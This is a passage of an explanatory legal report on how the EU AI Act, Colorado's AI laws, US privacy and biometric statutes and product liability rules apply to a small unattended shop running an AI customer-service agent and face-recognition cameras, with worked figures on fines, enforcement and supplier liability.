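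The provider of a listed system can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment. One example in the draft is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Software that ranked the applicants would not qualify, nor would any system that profiles people. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. The draft isn't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

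### The supplier has to reveal the AI

Under Article 50(1), providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This also applies to American providers that sell in the EU. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that providers of business platforms generally left it to the business to tell its customers. They can no longer do so in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider remains responsible for this regardless of who deploys the system.

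Under the guidelines, an opening message in which the chatbot identifies itself as AI is enough in most cases. Calling it an "assistant" is too vague, a sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count by itself, and "Services on this website use AI" is too general. On the telephone, the agent has to say that it is AI, because a distinctive tone is not enough.

The Commission thinks reminders will probably be necessary in some contexts, such as complaints handling, because people are more easily misled there. An agent might therefore have to repeat that it is AI when it refuses a refund, even if the customer saw a notice when she opened the chat. The provider must also make sure that the agent says it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused.

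The Act makes an exception if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left" and excludes systems open to a public that includes children or elderly people. A shop's chat window is open to everyone, so the supplier of the chat system can't rely on the exception, even if most customers are used to chatbots.

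The guidelines go further for agents, which should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If Mona emailed Stockholm's regulators in an employee's name today, the email would fail on both points. But if a customer's shopping agent orders from the shop's agent, neither has to reveal itself to the other, as long as no person is meant to receive the messages. The shopping agent should still tell its own user when it has relied on another AI system.

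The duty in Article 50(1) does not cover the cameras. The Commission considers that face-recognition access controls collect data passively and don't interact with anyone. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. If the example shop used its cameras to estimate the age of people buying alcohol, it would probably already have to tell them.

### When the shop becomes a provider

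A shop that switches on a supplier's agent and fills in its own returns policy is a deployer. It becomes a provider if it builds an agent, or pays someone else to build one, and uses it under its own name, even if it never sells the agent. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use, and they make no exception for small firms.

An owner who asks a freelancer, or an AI coding tool, to connect a general-purpose model to the shop's refund system could easily become a provider under the Act. The agent is then the shop's own, and the shop must make it identify itself as an AI and ensure that the text it generates carries a machine-readable mark. Providers of systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add the mark. The Commission encourages model developers to build such marking into their models, which would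 spare a small shop most of the work.

Whether branding makes a shop the provider is less clear. If a shop names a supplier's agent Milly and puts its own logo on the chat window, it has still neither developed the agent nor had it developed, so the branding alone probably doesn't make the shop the provider. In the Commission's example, a company becomes the provider of a new system when it both modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and uses it under its own name. A shop that adds long instructions and several new tools to a supplier's agent falls between these two cases.

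Article 50(1) also leaves a gap because it places no duty on a deployer that switches off the supplier's notice. Under the AI Act alone, it is hard to identify what the shop has done wrong. The supplier has probably breached its own duty if it lets shops switch off the notice, and the shop may have misled its customers by omission under ordinary EU consumer law.

The Act is stricter for high-risk systems. Article 25 makes a firm the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An owner who used a photo-sorting program to spot banned customers at the door could become a provider this way without realising it. The shop would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complied. The original supplier would have to help,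 unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

### The reworded duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the system does. The original wording, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, required firms to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

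EU legislators thought the old duty burdened small firms in particular. An earlier text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would have shifted the duty from firms to governments and the Commission. The final version keeps it on firms but requires less of them. This weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the website euaiact.com, claims that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

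The duty takes account of employees' experience and the people the system affects. It also covers others who operate the system for the firm, such as a freelancer. For the example shop, an hour or two of training might be enough. Employees should know how to stop the agent, how to find the refunds it has refused and why a face match can be wrong. The duty doesn't require anyone to be in the shop at night, but whoever reads the agent's messages the next morning should be able to recognise a mistake.

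### Why the watchlist camera is high-risk

The example shop's door cameras carry out what the Act calls remote biometric identification, because they identify people without their active involvement. A visitor only has to walk in for the software to compare their face with the watchlist.

Annex III lists such systems first, but only to the extent that other EU or national law permits them. Classifying a system as high-risk therefore does not make it legal. The Spanish decision against Mercadona suggests that the example shop's cameras would breach the GDPR in Spain, even if the shop met every duty in the AI Act.

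Annex III excludes systems used solely for verification, so it doesn't cover a kiosk where the shopper enters her phone number before showing her face.

If a shopper skips the phone number, the kiosk must pick her out from all 200 enrolled customers, and the exclusion doesn't apply. But Annex III covers only *remote* identification, and a shopper who looks into a kiosk to pay is actively involved. The Act's recitals also exempt confirming someone's identity solely to give her access to a service. The kiosk is therefore probably not high-risk.

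The argument that the high-risk rules don't apply is weaker if a ceiling camera recognises a shopper as she leaves with her shopping and charges her account. She agreed to this when she enrolled, perhaps months ago, but at that moment she does nothing except walk. The camera also has to measure everyone around her to find her. An owner who wants to stay outside the high-risk rules can ask shoppers for a phone number or a code first, which adds a few seconds to each purchase.

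### The ban on live face recognition

Article 5 bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions. The Act defines law enforcement as activities by the authorities or on their behalf, so the ban does not apply when the example shop uses its cameras for its own purposes, even though the shop is open to the public and the cameras work in real time.

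The Commission's draft on high-risk systems discusses the same phrase, "on behalf of", in connection with other uses. A private firm acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated a task to it or asked for its help in specific cases, but not if it acts voluntarily for its own purposes. A shop that looks for people it has barred is protecting its own stock, even if it later calls the police. If the police gave the shop a suspect's photograph and asked it to watch for him, the Act's ban might apply.

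The AI Act doesn't require a shop to get approval before using live face recognition, although the police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority even where an exception lets them use it. The difference makes some sense, because police can arrest people and a shop can usually only turn them away, but it means that shoppers' protection comes mostly from the GDPR.

Another ban, which does apply to private companies, forbids using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security footage. A watchlist of ten people the owner chose to keep out is not indiscriminate. A supplier offering a ready-made list of thousands of faces would have to explain where the images came from, and an owner should ask before subscribing.

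### What Article 26 requires of the shop

From 2 December 2027, a shop that uses a high-risk system has its own duties under Article 26, in addition to the provider's. For the watchlist cameras, the main ones are these:

- The shop must follow the provider's instructions. If they call for good lighting and photographs taken from the front, the owner can't use blurred stills from a ceiling camera instead.
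- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who has to wake the owner before overruling a match doesn't have the authority.
- It must make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The shop controls the watchlist, so it should remove photographs that are too poor to use.
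- It must monitor the system and report serious incidents at once to the provider and then to the authorities. If following the instructions may still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the shop has to stop using the system and report the risk.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. If the supplier stores them, the owner should get access in the contract.
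- It must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them. It must also tell its own employees before using the system at their workplace.

Most of this is close to what the FTC accused Rite Aid of neglecting. A careful owner could probably do it in a few hours a month if the supplier had written clear instructions. A sign at the door could inform visitors, and could be the same one the GDPR requires.

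For these systems, the Act requires logs of when the shop used the system, which database it searched, which images led to a match and who checked the result. The logs don't have to include the templates of visitors who matched nobody, and under the GDPR the shop should delete those almost immediately.

The shop does not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. That duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The cameras would still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

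### Two people before the door locks

Article 14(5) is much harder for an unattended shop. It requires the provider to ensure that a deployer takes no action or decision based on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule would reach the shop through the provider's design and instructions, which Article 26 obliges the shop to follow.

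A shop therefore could not lawfully let a camera match automatically trigger a locked door, a refusal at the checkout or a message to the police. Facewatch's plan to alert British police within seconds would be very hard to reconcile with this rule if the company offered the service in the EU.

An unattended shop could comply, because the rule doesn't require the two people to be in the shop. They could compare the photographs on their phones. The recitals allow them to come from different organisations, so one could work for the camera supplier. The recitals also allow each person's check to be recorded automatically in the logs.

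In the first, two people are always on call. The example shop gets only about 49 alerts a year, but each of its four employees would have to be available every second night. Preventing thefts would save perhaps €450 a year, which would not cover the cost. A supplier serving hundreds of shops might do it more cheaply.

In the second arrangement, the shop serves everyone at night and two employees check any match in the morning. This costs almost nothing, but by then the banned person has left with his shopping. The shop learns only who came in, which is a weak reason for measuring every visitor's face and would make the system even harder to justify under the GDPR.

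The second check should prevent some mistakes. If each person wrongly accepted one false match in five, and their errors were independent, the 40 wrong alerts a year would lead to fewer than two wrong refusals. In practice their errors would overlap, because both would be looking at the same photograph of someone who resembles the visitor. A second check also wouldn't catch a false watchlist entry like Byron Long's.

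### Fines of up to €18,000 or €42,000

The Act sets each maximum fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and whichever is higher for large ones. For breaches of Article 26 or Article 50, the figures are €15 million or 3%. For banned practices, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports figures of €35 million or 7%.

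| Breach | Fixed maximum | Percentage of turnover | Maximum for the example shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned practice | €35 million | 7% | €42,000 |
| The duties of deployers, or disclosure | €15 million | 3% | €18,000 |
| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €6,000 |

For a small firm, the percentage of turnover in effect always sets the maximum fine, because the fixed €15 million would be the lower figure only if turnover exceeded €500 million. The GDPR uses the higher figure instead, so the same shop with the same cameras faces a theoretical maximum of €20 million, more than 1,100 times the AI Act's €18,000. In Illinois, scanning 2,000 visitors without consent could cost the shop at least $1,000 per visitor, compared with €9 per visitor under the AI Act.

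The Act sets maximum fines for some breaches, but not for a breach of Article 4. Member states must still set penalties for any breach, and these can include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

National authorities have been able to enforce most of the Act since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), although some are better prepared than others. If the agent's supplier also developed the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the supplier, while a national authority supervises the shop. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach, including a customer who thought she was talking to a person. The Act doesn't entitle her to compensation, so she would have to seek it under other laws, such as the GDPR or product liability rules.

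### For and against the delay

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's legislators said that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that applying the rules on time would have raised costs too much. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission was due to publish its guidance on classification by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared in May, and guidance on how to comply was still to come.

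This argument is fairly good when applied to small deployers. Most of a shop's duties depend on the provider's instructions, and a provider without standards can't easily write those instructions. Mills cites a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems cost between €23,850 and €40,400 each to bring into compliance. Providers would presumably pay most of that. A provider with 500 customers could recover €40,400 by charging each about €81. A shop that had accidentally become a provider would have to pay the whole cost itself, and even the lower estimate is more than its maximum fine of €18,000.

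However, people remain exposed to these systems in the meantime. At 40 wrong alerts a year, the example shop would produce about 53 wrong alerts over the 16 months, and the Act would not require two people to check them. The GDPR still applies, but its enforcement can take years, as the Spanish cases show.

The more serious objection is that Article 111 exempts systems first marketed before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. The amendments clarify that the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. The example shop could therefore install a camera system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the supplier had lawfully sold the same model in 2027 and had not redesigned it.

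HumanXAI (2026) reports that critics worry this rewards companies for bringing products to market before the deadline, and gives the example of a hiring tool that might stay outside the rules indefinitely. The original Act had a similar exception, but the delay gives suppliers 16 more months to use it. The advantage may not last long for software that changes often. Replacing the matching model in a camera system is arguably a significant change and fixing a bug is not, but a shop owner may not know which one the latest update did.

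Some critics think the amendments did too little to reduce the burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only bought itself time with changes that are "more cosmetic than real". Civil society groups, however, urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

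### What small deployers gain from the amendments

Most of the relief for small firms in the amendments is for providers. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, run a simpler quality management system and get priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, where firms can test new systems under supervision. These measures don't help a shop that buys its agent and cameras from someone else.

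The amendments give the example shop, as a deployer, a weaker duty on AI literacy and more time before the high-risk rules apply. The lower cap on fines was already in the 2024 Act, and the amendments extended part of it to somewhat larger companies. The shop can also expect free advice, since national authorities may give guidance to small firms. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, has already published an explanation of the duty to disclose the use of an AI.

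The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, which have no size threshold. A shop with four employees needs two people to confirm a match, just as a supermarket chain does. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26 that pay particular attention to small firms, but the amended Act sets no deadline for that part of the guidance. The guidelines would help unattended shops most by clarifying whether one employee and one person at the camera supplier, each looking at a phone, would be enough.

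## Which small firms are exempt, and who pursues the rest: Colorado's AI law and others

The EU caps fines lower for small deployers but gives them the same duties as large ones. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one passed by an American state, instead excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of the duties. That exemption never took effect, because Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it with one that has no size threshold. A court order currently stops the state from enforcing either law.

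### What Colorado offered firms with fewer than 50 employees

Colorado's 2024 law mainly covered consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or insurance. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a deployer whose AI system made or substantially influenced such decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex.

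The Colorado General Assembly's bill, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees (two half-time employees count as one) from running a risk management programme, assessing their AI systems' impact every year, and publishing a statement about those systems on their website.

The relief came with conditions, which had to hold for as long as the firm used the system:

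- The firm did not use its own data to train the system.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
- Any further learning by the system relied on data from elsewhere. Read literally, the text requires the system to go on learning, which would exclude one that had stopped. Legislators can hardly have meant that.
- If the developer had given the firm an impact assessment covering much the same ground as the firm's own would have, the firm made it available to consumers.

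An owner could have lost the relief without noticing, for instance by uploading two years of customer emails for the supplier to fine-tune the agent on. Typing a returns policy into the agent's instructions probably would not have counted as training.

The other duties applied to firms of every size. A deployer had to tell people before it used the system to make a decision about them, explain any unfavourable decision, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal to a human where technically feasible. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had to report this to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Any firm whose AI dealt with consumers had to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

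This division was fairly sensible, because the three duties lifted for small firms cost roughly the same however many customers a firm has. If a lawyer charged $6,000 for an impact assessment, that would be 1% of the example shop's annual turnover but 0.001% of the turnover of a chain that sells $600 million a year. Explanations and appeals cost more as a firm makes more decisions, so a small firm pays less for them.

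Headcount is an odd measure of size for a business run by AI agents. If software does the work that staff would otherwise do, a firm with four employees could make decisions about a million people and still count as small.

### Postponed, replaced and paused

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law while warning that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Many in the technology industry feared the law would drive companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A Colorado General Assembly bill, *SB25-318* (2025), would have broadened the exemption based on employee numbers, but it failed. In August 2025 the legislature moved the law's start from February to June 2026.

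In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. It argued that the discrimination rules would force developers to change their models' output to suit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Governor Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. A deployer must post a notice and explain any unfavourable decision, including the technology's part in it, within 30 days. The person affected can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent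 commercially reasonable". The deployer must keep records for three years.

The legislature removed the exemption for small firms, but it also dropped the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement for everyone, so firms with 50 or more employees gained most. It also dropped the general duties to take reasonable care and to reveal that a chatbot is AI. The main new duty for a small firm is record-keeping.

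Colorado's law does not list selling groceries as a covered decision. It also excludes customer service triage, product recommendations and identity checks to prevent fraud. The example shop could therefore let its agent quote prices and refuse refunds in Colorado, and use its cameras to turn a visitor away, without triggering any duty under the law.

If the agent also screened applicants for a part-time job, the shop would have the same duties as a national chain. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). If a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, failing to give notice to 50 applicants could cost the shop up to $1 million. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must first give a firm 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the firm broke the law knowingly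 or repeatedly.

### Whether Washington has displaced state AI laws

When Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January, no one will be able to enforce it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The order also permanently bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request, even if xAI loses. The rules are due by 1 January, so xAI might not file until late January, and the judge could take months to rule.

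The state agreed to this pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly filed the request to suspend the case's deadlines. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October.

The Justice Department's intervention was its first against a state AI law under an executive order of December 2025. The order's policy, Baker McKenzie notes, is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws. In July 2026 the administration made a further proposal against such laws, singling out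 the Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The lawsuits have had mixed results. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, again with the Justice Department's support. A federal judge refused to block that law in September, mainly because xAI had waited until days before it took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling therefore does little to settle how far states may regulate AI. xAI has appealed.

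The outcome matters less to a shop than it may seem, because most of the shop's exposure comes from contract law, card disputes and older biometrics statutes, which a federal override aimed at AI laws would not obviously affect.

### The example shop under other size thresholds

California's privacy law bases coverage on revenue and data instead of staff numbers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough for a firm to be covered: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data. The example shop would need about 47 times its turnover to meet the first test or 50 times its customers to meet the second. It therefore also falls outside California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's.

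Texas and Nebraska exempt firms that count as small businesses under federal definitions. For a convenience store, the federal limit is tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. Exempt firms still cannot sell sensitive data, including face templates, without the person's consent. Texas counts a transfer in return for anything valuable as a sale, so a store that gives its camera supplier customers' face templates in exchange for a discount, without their consent, might break this rule.

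Colorado's general privacy law normally applies only to firms that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if the firm earns money from selling data. But an amendment in force since July 2025 covers firms that handle any amount of biometric data. The shop would need a customer's consent to make a template of their face, much as it would under BIPA, which has no threshold either.

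Texas has a separate, older biometric statute that also has no size threshold. It requires notice and consent, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An owner who had read that Texas privacy law exempts small firms could install the door cameras and face a theoretical maximum penalty of $50 million for 2,000 visitors.

| Law | Size threshold | Result for the example shop | Who enforces it |
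|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI law of 2024 (never applied) | Three duties lifted below 50 employees | Only had to reveal that its agent was AI | Attorney general |
| Colorado's replacement (from January 2027) | None | No duties, unless the agent helps to decide on jobs, credit or another listed matter | Attorney general, currently barred |
| California privacy law | About $28 million, 100,000 consumers, or over half of revenue from data | Exempt | State privacy agency and attorney general |
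| Texas and Nebraska privacy laws | Federal small-business limits | Exempt, except for selling sensitive data | Attorney general |
| Colorado biometric amendment | None | Covered | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| Texas biometric law | None | Covered | Attorney general |

A customer can't sue under any of these laws over a face scan or an automated decision, so the shop faces consequences only if a public official decides to pursue it.

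### When no duty applies

"Enforcement gap" can mean that no duty applies to a firm, that a duty applies but nobody enforces it, or that the customer has a remedy that isn't worth claiming. The difference matters because more inspectors wouldn't help the customers of an exempt shop, and a new duty would do little for customers who never claim.

By the usual federal count, businesses with fewer than 500 employees make up about 99.9% of American businesses and employ a little under half of private-sector workers. A law that exempts small businesses as the federal government defines them, as a Texas law does, therefore exempts nearly every firm but a much smaller share of economic activity.

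An exempt firm still has duties under other laws. The example shop can ignore California's privacy law, but it can't mislead customers there about prices or blame its AI for a false promise. An exemption leaves the largest gap where no other law addressed the harm. For example, older law recognises very little of what a Californian loses when refused entry because of a false match.

### When a duty applies and nobody enforces it

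Colorado's budget shows that the legislature expected little enforcement. In the fiscal note, legislative staff give the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a post, for one year, to write the rules. After that, the department's staff must divide their time between complaints about automated decisions and all other complaints about deceptive trade practices. Legislative staff also assume that firms will obey the law, so there will be few court cases.

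Weiser has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and leaves both terms undefined. Weiser's last term also ends in January, days after the law takes effect. If his successor keeps to the policy, owners who have never heard of the law will be among the lowest enforcement priorities.

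From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought against deployers and how often it gave firms time to correct a violation. The report doesn't have to include the firms' sizes, so it may not show whether the office pursued small ones.

Many EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating their AI Act authorities. Designation is also a poor guide to how ready a country is to enforce the Act. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, while Ireland divided the work among fifteen existing regulators, most of which already had other duties. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, only four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to shops' cameras.

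Whether a regulator has to respond to complaints may matter more than money. European data protection authorities must handle each complaint and investigate it as far as appropriate. Because of this duty, one gym member's objection to a fingerprint reader led to an inquiry of more than 17 months, and small Italian employers were fined a few thousand euros. The FTC and the UK's CMA can decline to pursue a complaint about a small shop. The AI Act is closer to the FTC and CMA model, since authorities only have to take complaints into account when they decide what to look at.

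A 1996 US law, the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act, also requires federal agencies to have a policy of reducing or waiving civil penalties for small entities in appropriate cases. An agency can require the firm to correct the violation, and it can exclude firms that broke the law wilfully or endangered people from this relief.

This would do little to help the example shop. The FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first unfair practice, so there would be no penalty to reduce. The 1996 law also doesn't bind state attorneys general or affect damages that a court awards to customers. The Illinois shop that scanned 2,000 faces would still owe whatever damages the judge awarded. Colorado's 60 days to correct a violation would help a small firm more, although large firms get them too.

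### When the customer could claim but doesn't

"Only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", the American judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2004 decision on class actions. The evidence mostly supports him. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined private arbitration, which many financial contracts require instead of court. It found that consumers brought only about 25 cases a year for amounts of $1,000 or less, in markets with many millions of customers.

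People often fail to collect compensation even when someone else has handled the lawsuit. The FTC studied class action settlements in 2019 and found that in the median case requiring a claim form, 9% of people who received notice sent one in. The average, weighted by case size, was 4%.

Suppose the example shop overcharges 400 customers a year by an average of $5, or $2,000 in total. If 9% of them asked for a refund, the shop would pay back $180 and keep $1,820. The actual percentage could be higher, since messaging a shop is easier than filling in a legal form. It could also be lower, because shoppers have to notice the wrong price themselves, whereas class members get a letter about the problem.

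A new duty or a larger fine would do little for these customers. The shop could do more, because it can search its records of every sale for the same error. An owner who confirms one overcharge could tell the agent to find the other 399 and refund them before anyone asks. Regulators can encourage this, as the CMA does by reducing fines for firms that repay customers early.

### The arguments over exempting small firms

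The main argument for exemptions is that compliance has a fixed cost, which a small firm spreads over fewer sales. This is hard to dispute, but there is little evidence about how large the cost is. Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses, as Crenshaw complains. The European Commission's estimates for high-risk systems mostly concern the companies that build them.

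The argument is also much weaker for appeals than for impact assessments. Suppose the example shop's agent turned down 45 job applicants in a year and five of them asked for a person to review the decision. At half an hour each, the reviews would take two and a half hours, which is too little work to justify exempting the shop from offering them.

Supporters of exemptions also say that heavy rules protect large companies from competition. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found some support for this in their study of the GDPR. Within a week of the law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, which left the market about 17% more concentrated. Websites' use of suppliers had recovered by the end of the year. The study is about suppliers, so it does not show that small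 shops lost business to large ones. If anything, it suggests that exempting small shops would not address the competition problem among suppliers.

Opponents of exemptions rightly reply that the same wrong harms a customer just as much when the firm is small. Someone overcharged $30 is $30 poorer whether she was in a corner shop or a supermarket, and a false accusation of theft is no less humiliating in a small shop. One small shop does less total harm than a chain, so a regulator with a few investigators has good reason to start with the chains. But that doesn't justify leaving the small shop's customers without any rights.

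The other objection is that small shops buy the same software. If a supplier had 5,000 customers like the example shop, and a faulty update made the agent overcharge by $3 on one visit in a hundred, each shop would wrongly collect $1,200 a year, too little for any owner or regulator to notice. Together, the shops would collect $6 million a year through two million wrong charges.

There is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can spread this widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. People noticed within hours because the screens went blank, but a $3 pricing error could go unnoticed for much longer.

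It makes more sense to make the supplier responsible for catching such a fault than to end the exemption for shops, which would leave 5,000 owners each looking for an error that only the supplier can see as a pattern. Colorado's 2024 law did this only in part, because a small deployer had to pass on the developer's impact assessment only if the developer had provided one. Its replacement requires developers to disclose known limitations and to tell deployers about updates likely to change how the system performs. But these duties, too, apply only to decisions about jobs, loans and the other listed matters, so they don't cover a company that supplies pricing agents to 5,000 grocers.

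## Who pays in the end: suppliers, insurers and firms that cannot pay

A small firm is accountable to its customers for its AI agent, but the supplier may have misled the firm. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, an Arizona company that sold small businesses a telephone agent it said could replace their customer-service staff. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI and its owners had taken about $19 million from buyers since early 2023.

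### What Air AI sold

Most buyers paid between $15,000 and $30,000 for an "access card", a bundle of software and business coaching. A licence to resell the agent to other firms cost up to $100,000. For the example shop, $30,000 would be 5% of annual turnover.

Air AI advertised an agent that worked round the clock and "requires zero management". The FTC alleged that some buyers never received the agent. Others found that it often couldn't place calls, book appointments or take down an email address.

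One Air AI customer spent months building a test agent to show to a building company. It read out parts of its script that people were not meant to hear, hung up on them moments after they answered, and made up answers to questions he hadn't prepared it for. He decided not to present it. If he had sold it and it had quoted a false price for a house, the house buyer would have complained to the building company, which would have complained to him, and he would have complained to Air AI.

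He would have got little from Air AI, although its contracts promised generous refunds. Access card buyers could get their money back if they did not earn at least double the price within six months. Licence holders who met certain conditions, such as making a set number of calls, could get a full refund for any reason after 120 days. The FTC alleged that Air AI rarely paid these refunds. In August 2024 one of the owners emailed buyers that the company was "completely out of cash", but it kept selling licences. At least four buyers sued that year, and Air AI did not defend itself in at least three of those cases.

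The FTC alleged individual losses of up to $100,000 in its complaint, but gave a figure of $250,000 when it announced the case. The two sides settled before a court decided whether the allegations were true. The proposed order would impose an $18 million judgment on Air AI and its operators, with all but $50,000 suspended because they cannot pay. The suspension depends on the defendants' sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities. The FTC asked the court to approve the order on 24 March 2026, and its website still listed the case as pending in May.

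If the FTC shared out $50,000 in proportion to losses of $19 million, someone who paid $30,000 would get back about $79. Unlike in the Rite Aid case, the FTC could ask for money because it accused Air AI of breaking specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities.

### Recovering a loss from the supplier

A shop that has paid a customer for its agent's mistake can try to recover the money from a supplier that is still solvent:

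- The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the shop.
- The shop can sue for breach of contract if the agent did not do what the supplier promised, or for misrepresentation if the supplier lied to make the sale.
- If both companies caused the customer's loss, a court may make the supplier pay a share. California's AB 316 leaves this open.

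Standard terms often close off most of these routes. OpenAI's terms for business customers have for several years limited its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Their indemnity covers claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but not claims about wrong prices or false promises. Shopify provides its platform "as is" and requires merchants to indemnify it against claims arising from their sales, including refund disputes.

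If the example shop pays 100 a month for its agent and the contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, the shop could recover at most 1,200. That is less than a fifth of the £6,400 the British shop would have lost by honouring its chatbot's 80% discount.

A shop of this size can seldom negotiate better terms, because a supplier that earns 1,200 a year from a customer won't pay a lawyer to discuss the contract. The shop usually accepts the supplier's terms by ticking a box. The supplier also has a fairly good reason for the cap, since it might not survive a faulty update if it had promised to cover every shop's losses. The owner can still compare suppliers, though rival products often have similar terms.

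English law gives the shop some help, because a supplier that limits its liability in its standard terms may have to show that the limit is reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error cost a local council more than £1 million, and the court rejected the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. But a shop with four employees is less able than a council to afford such a lawsuit. American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses.

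### The new EU rules on defective products

A customer in the EU can sometimes claim directly from the supplier, whatever the shop agreed to. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including an AI system that runs on the supplier's servers. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

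The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that her account is likely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product's ability to go on learning after release also counts in deciding whether it is defective.

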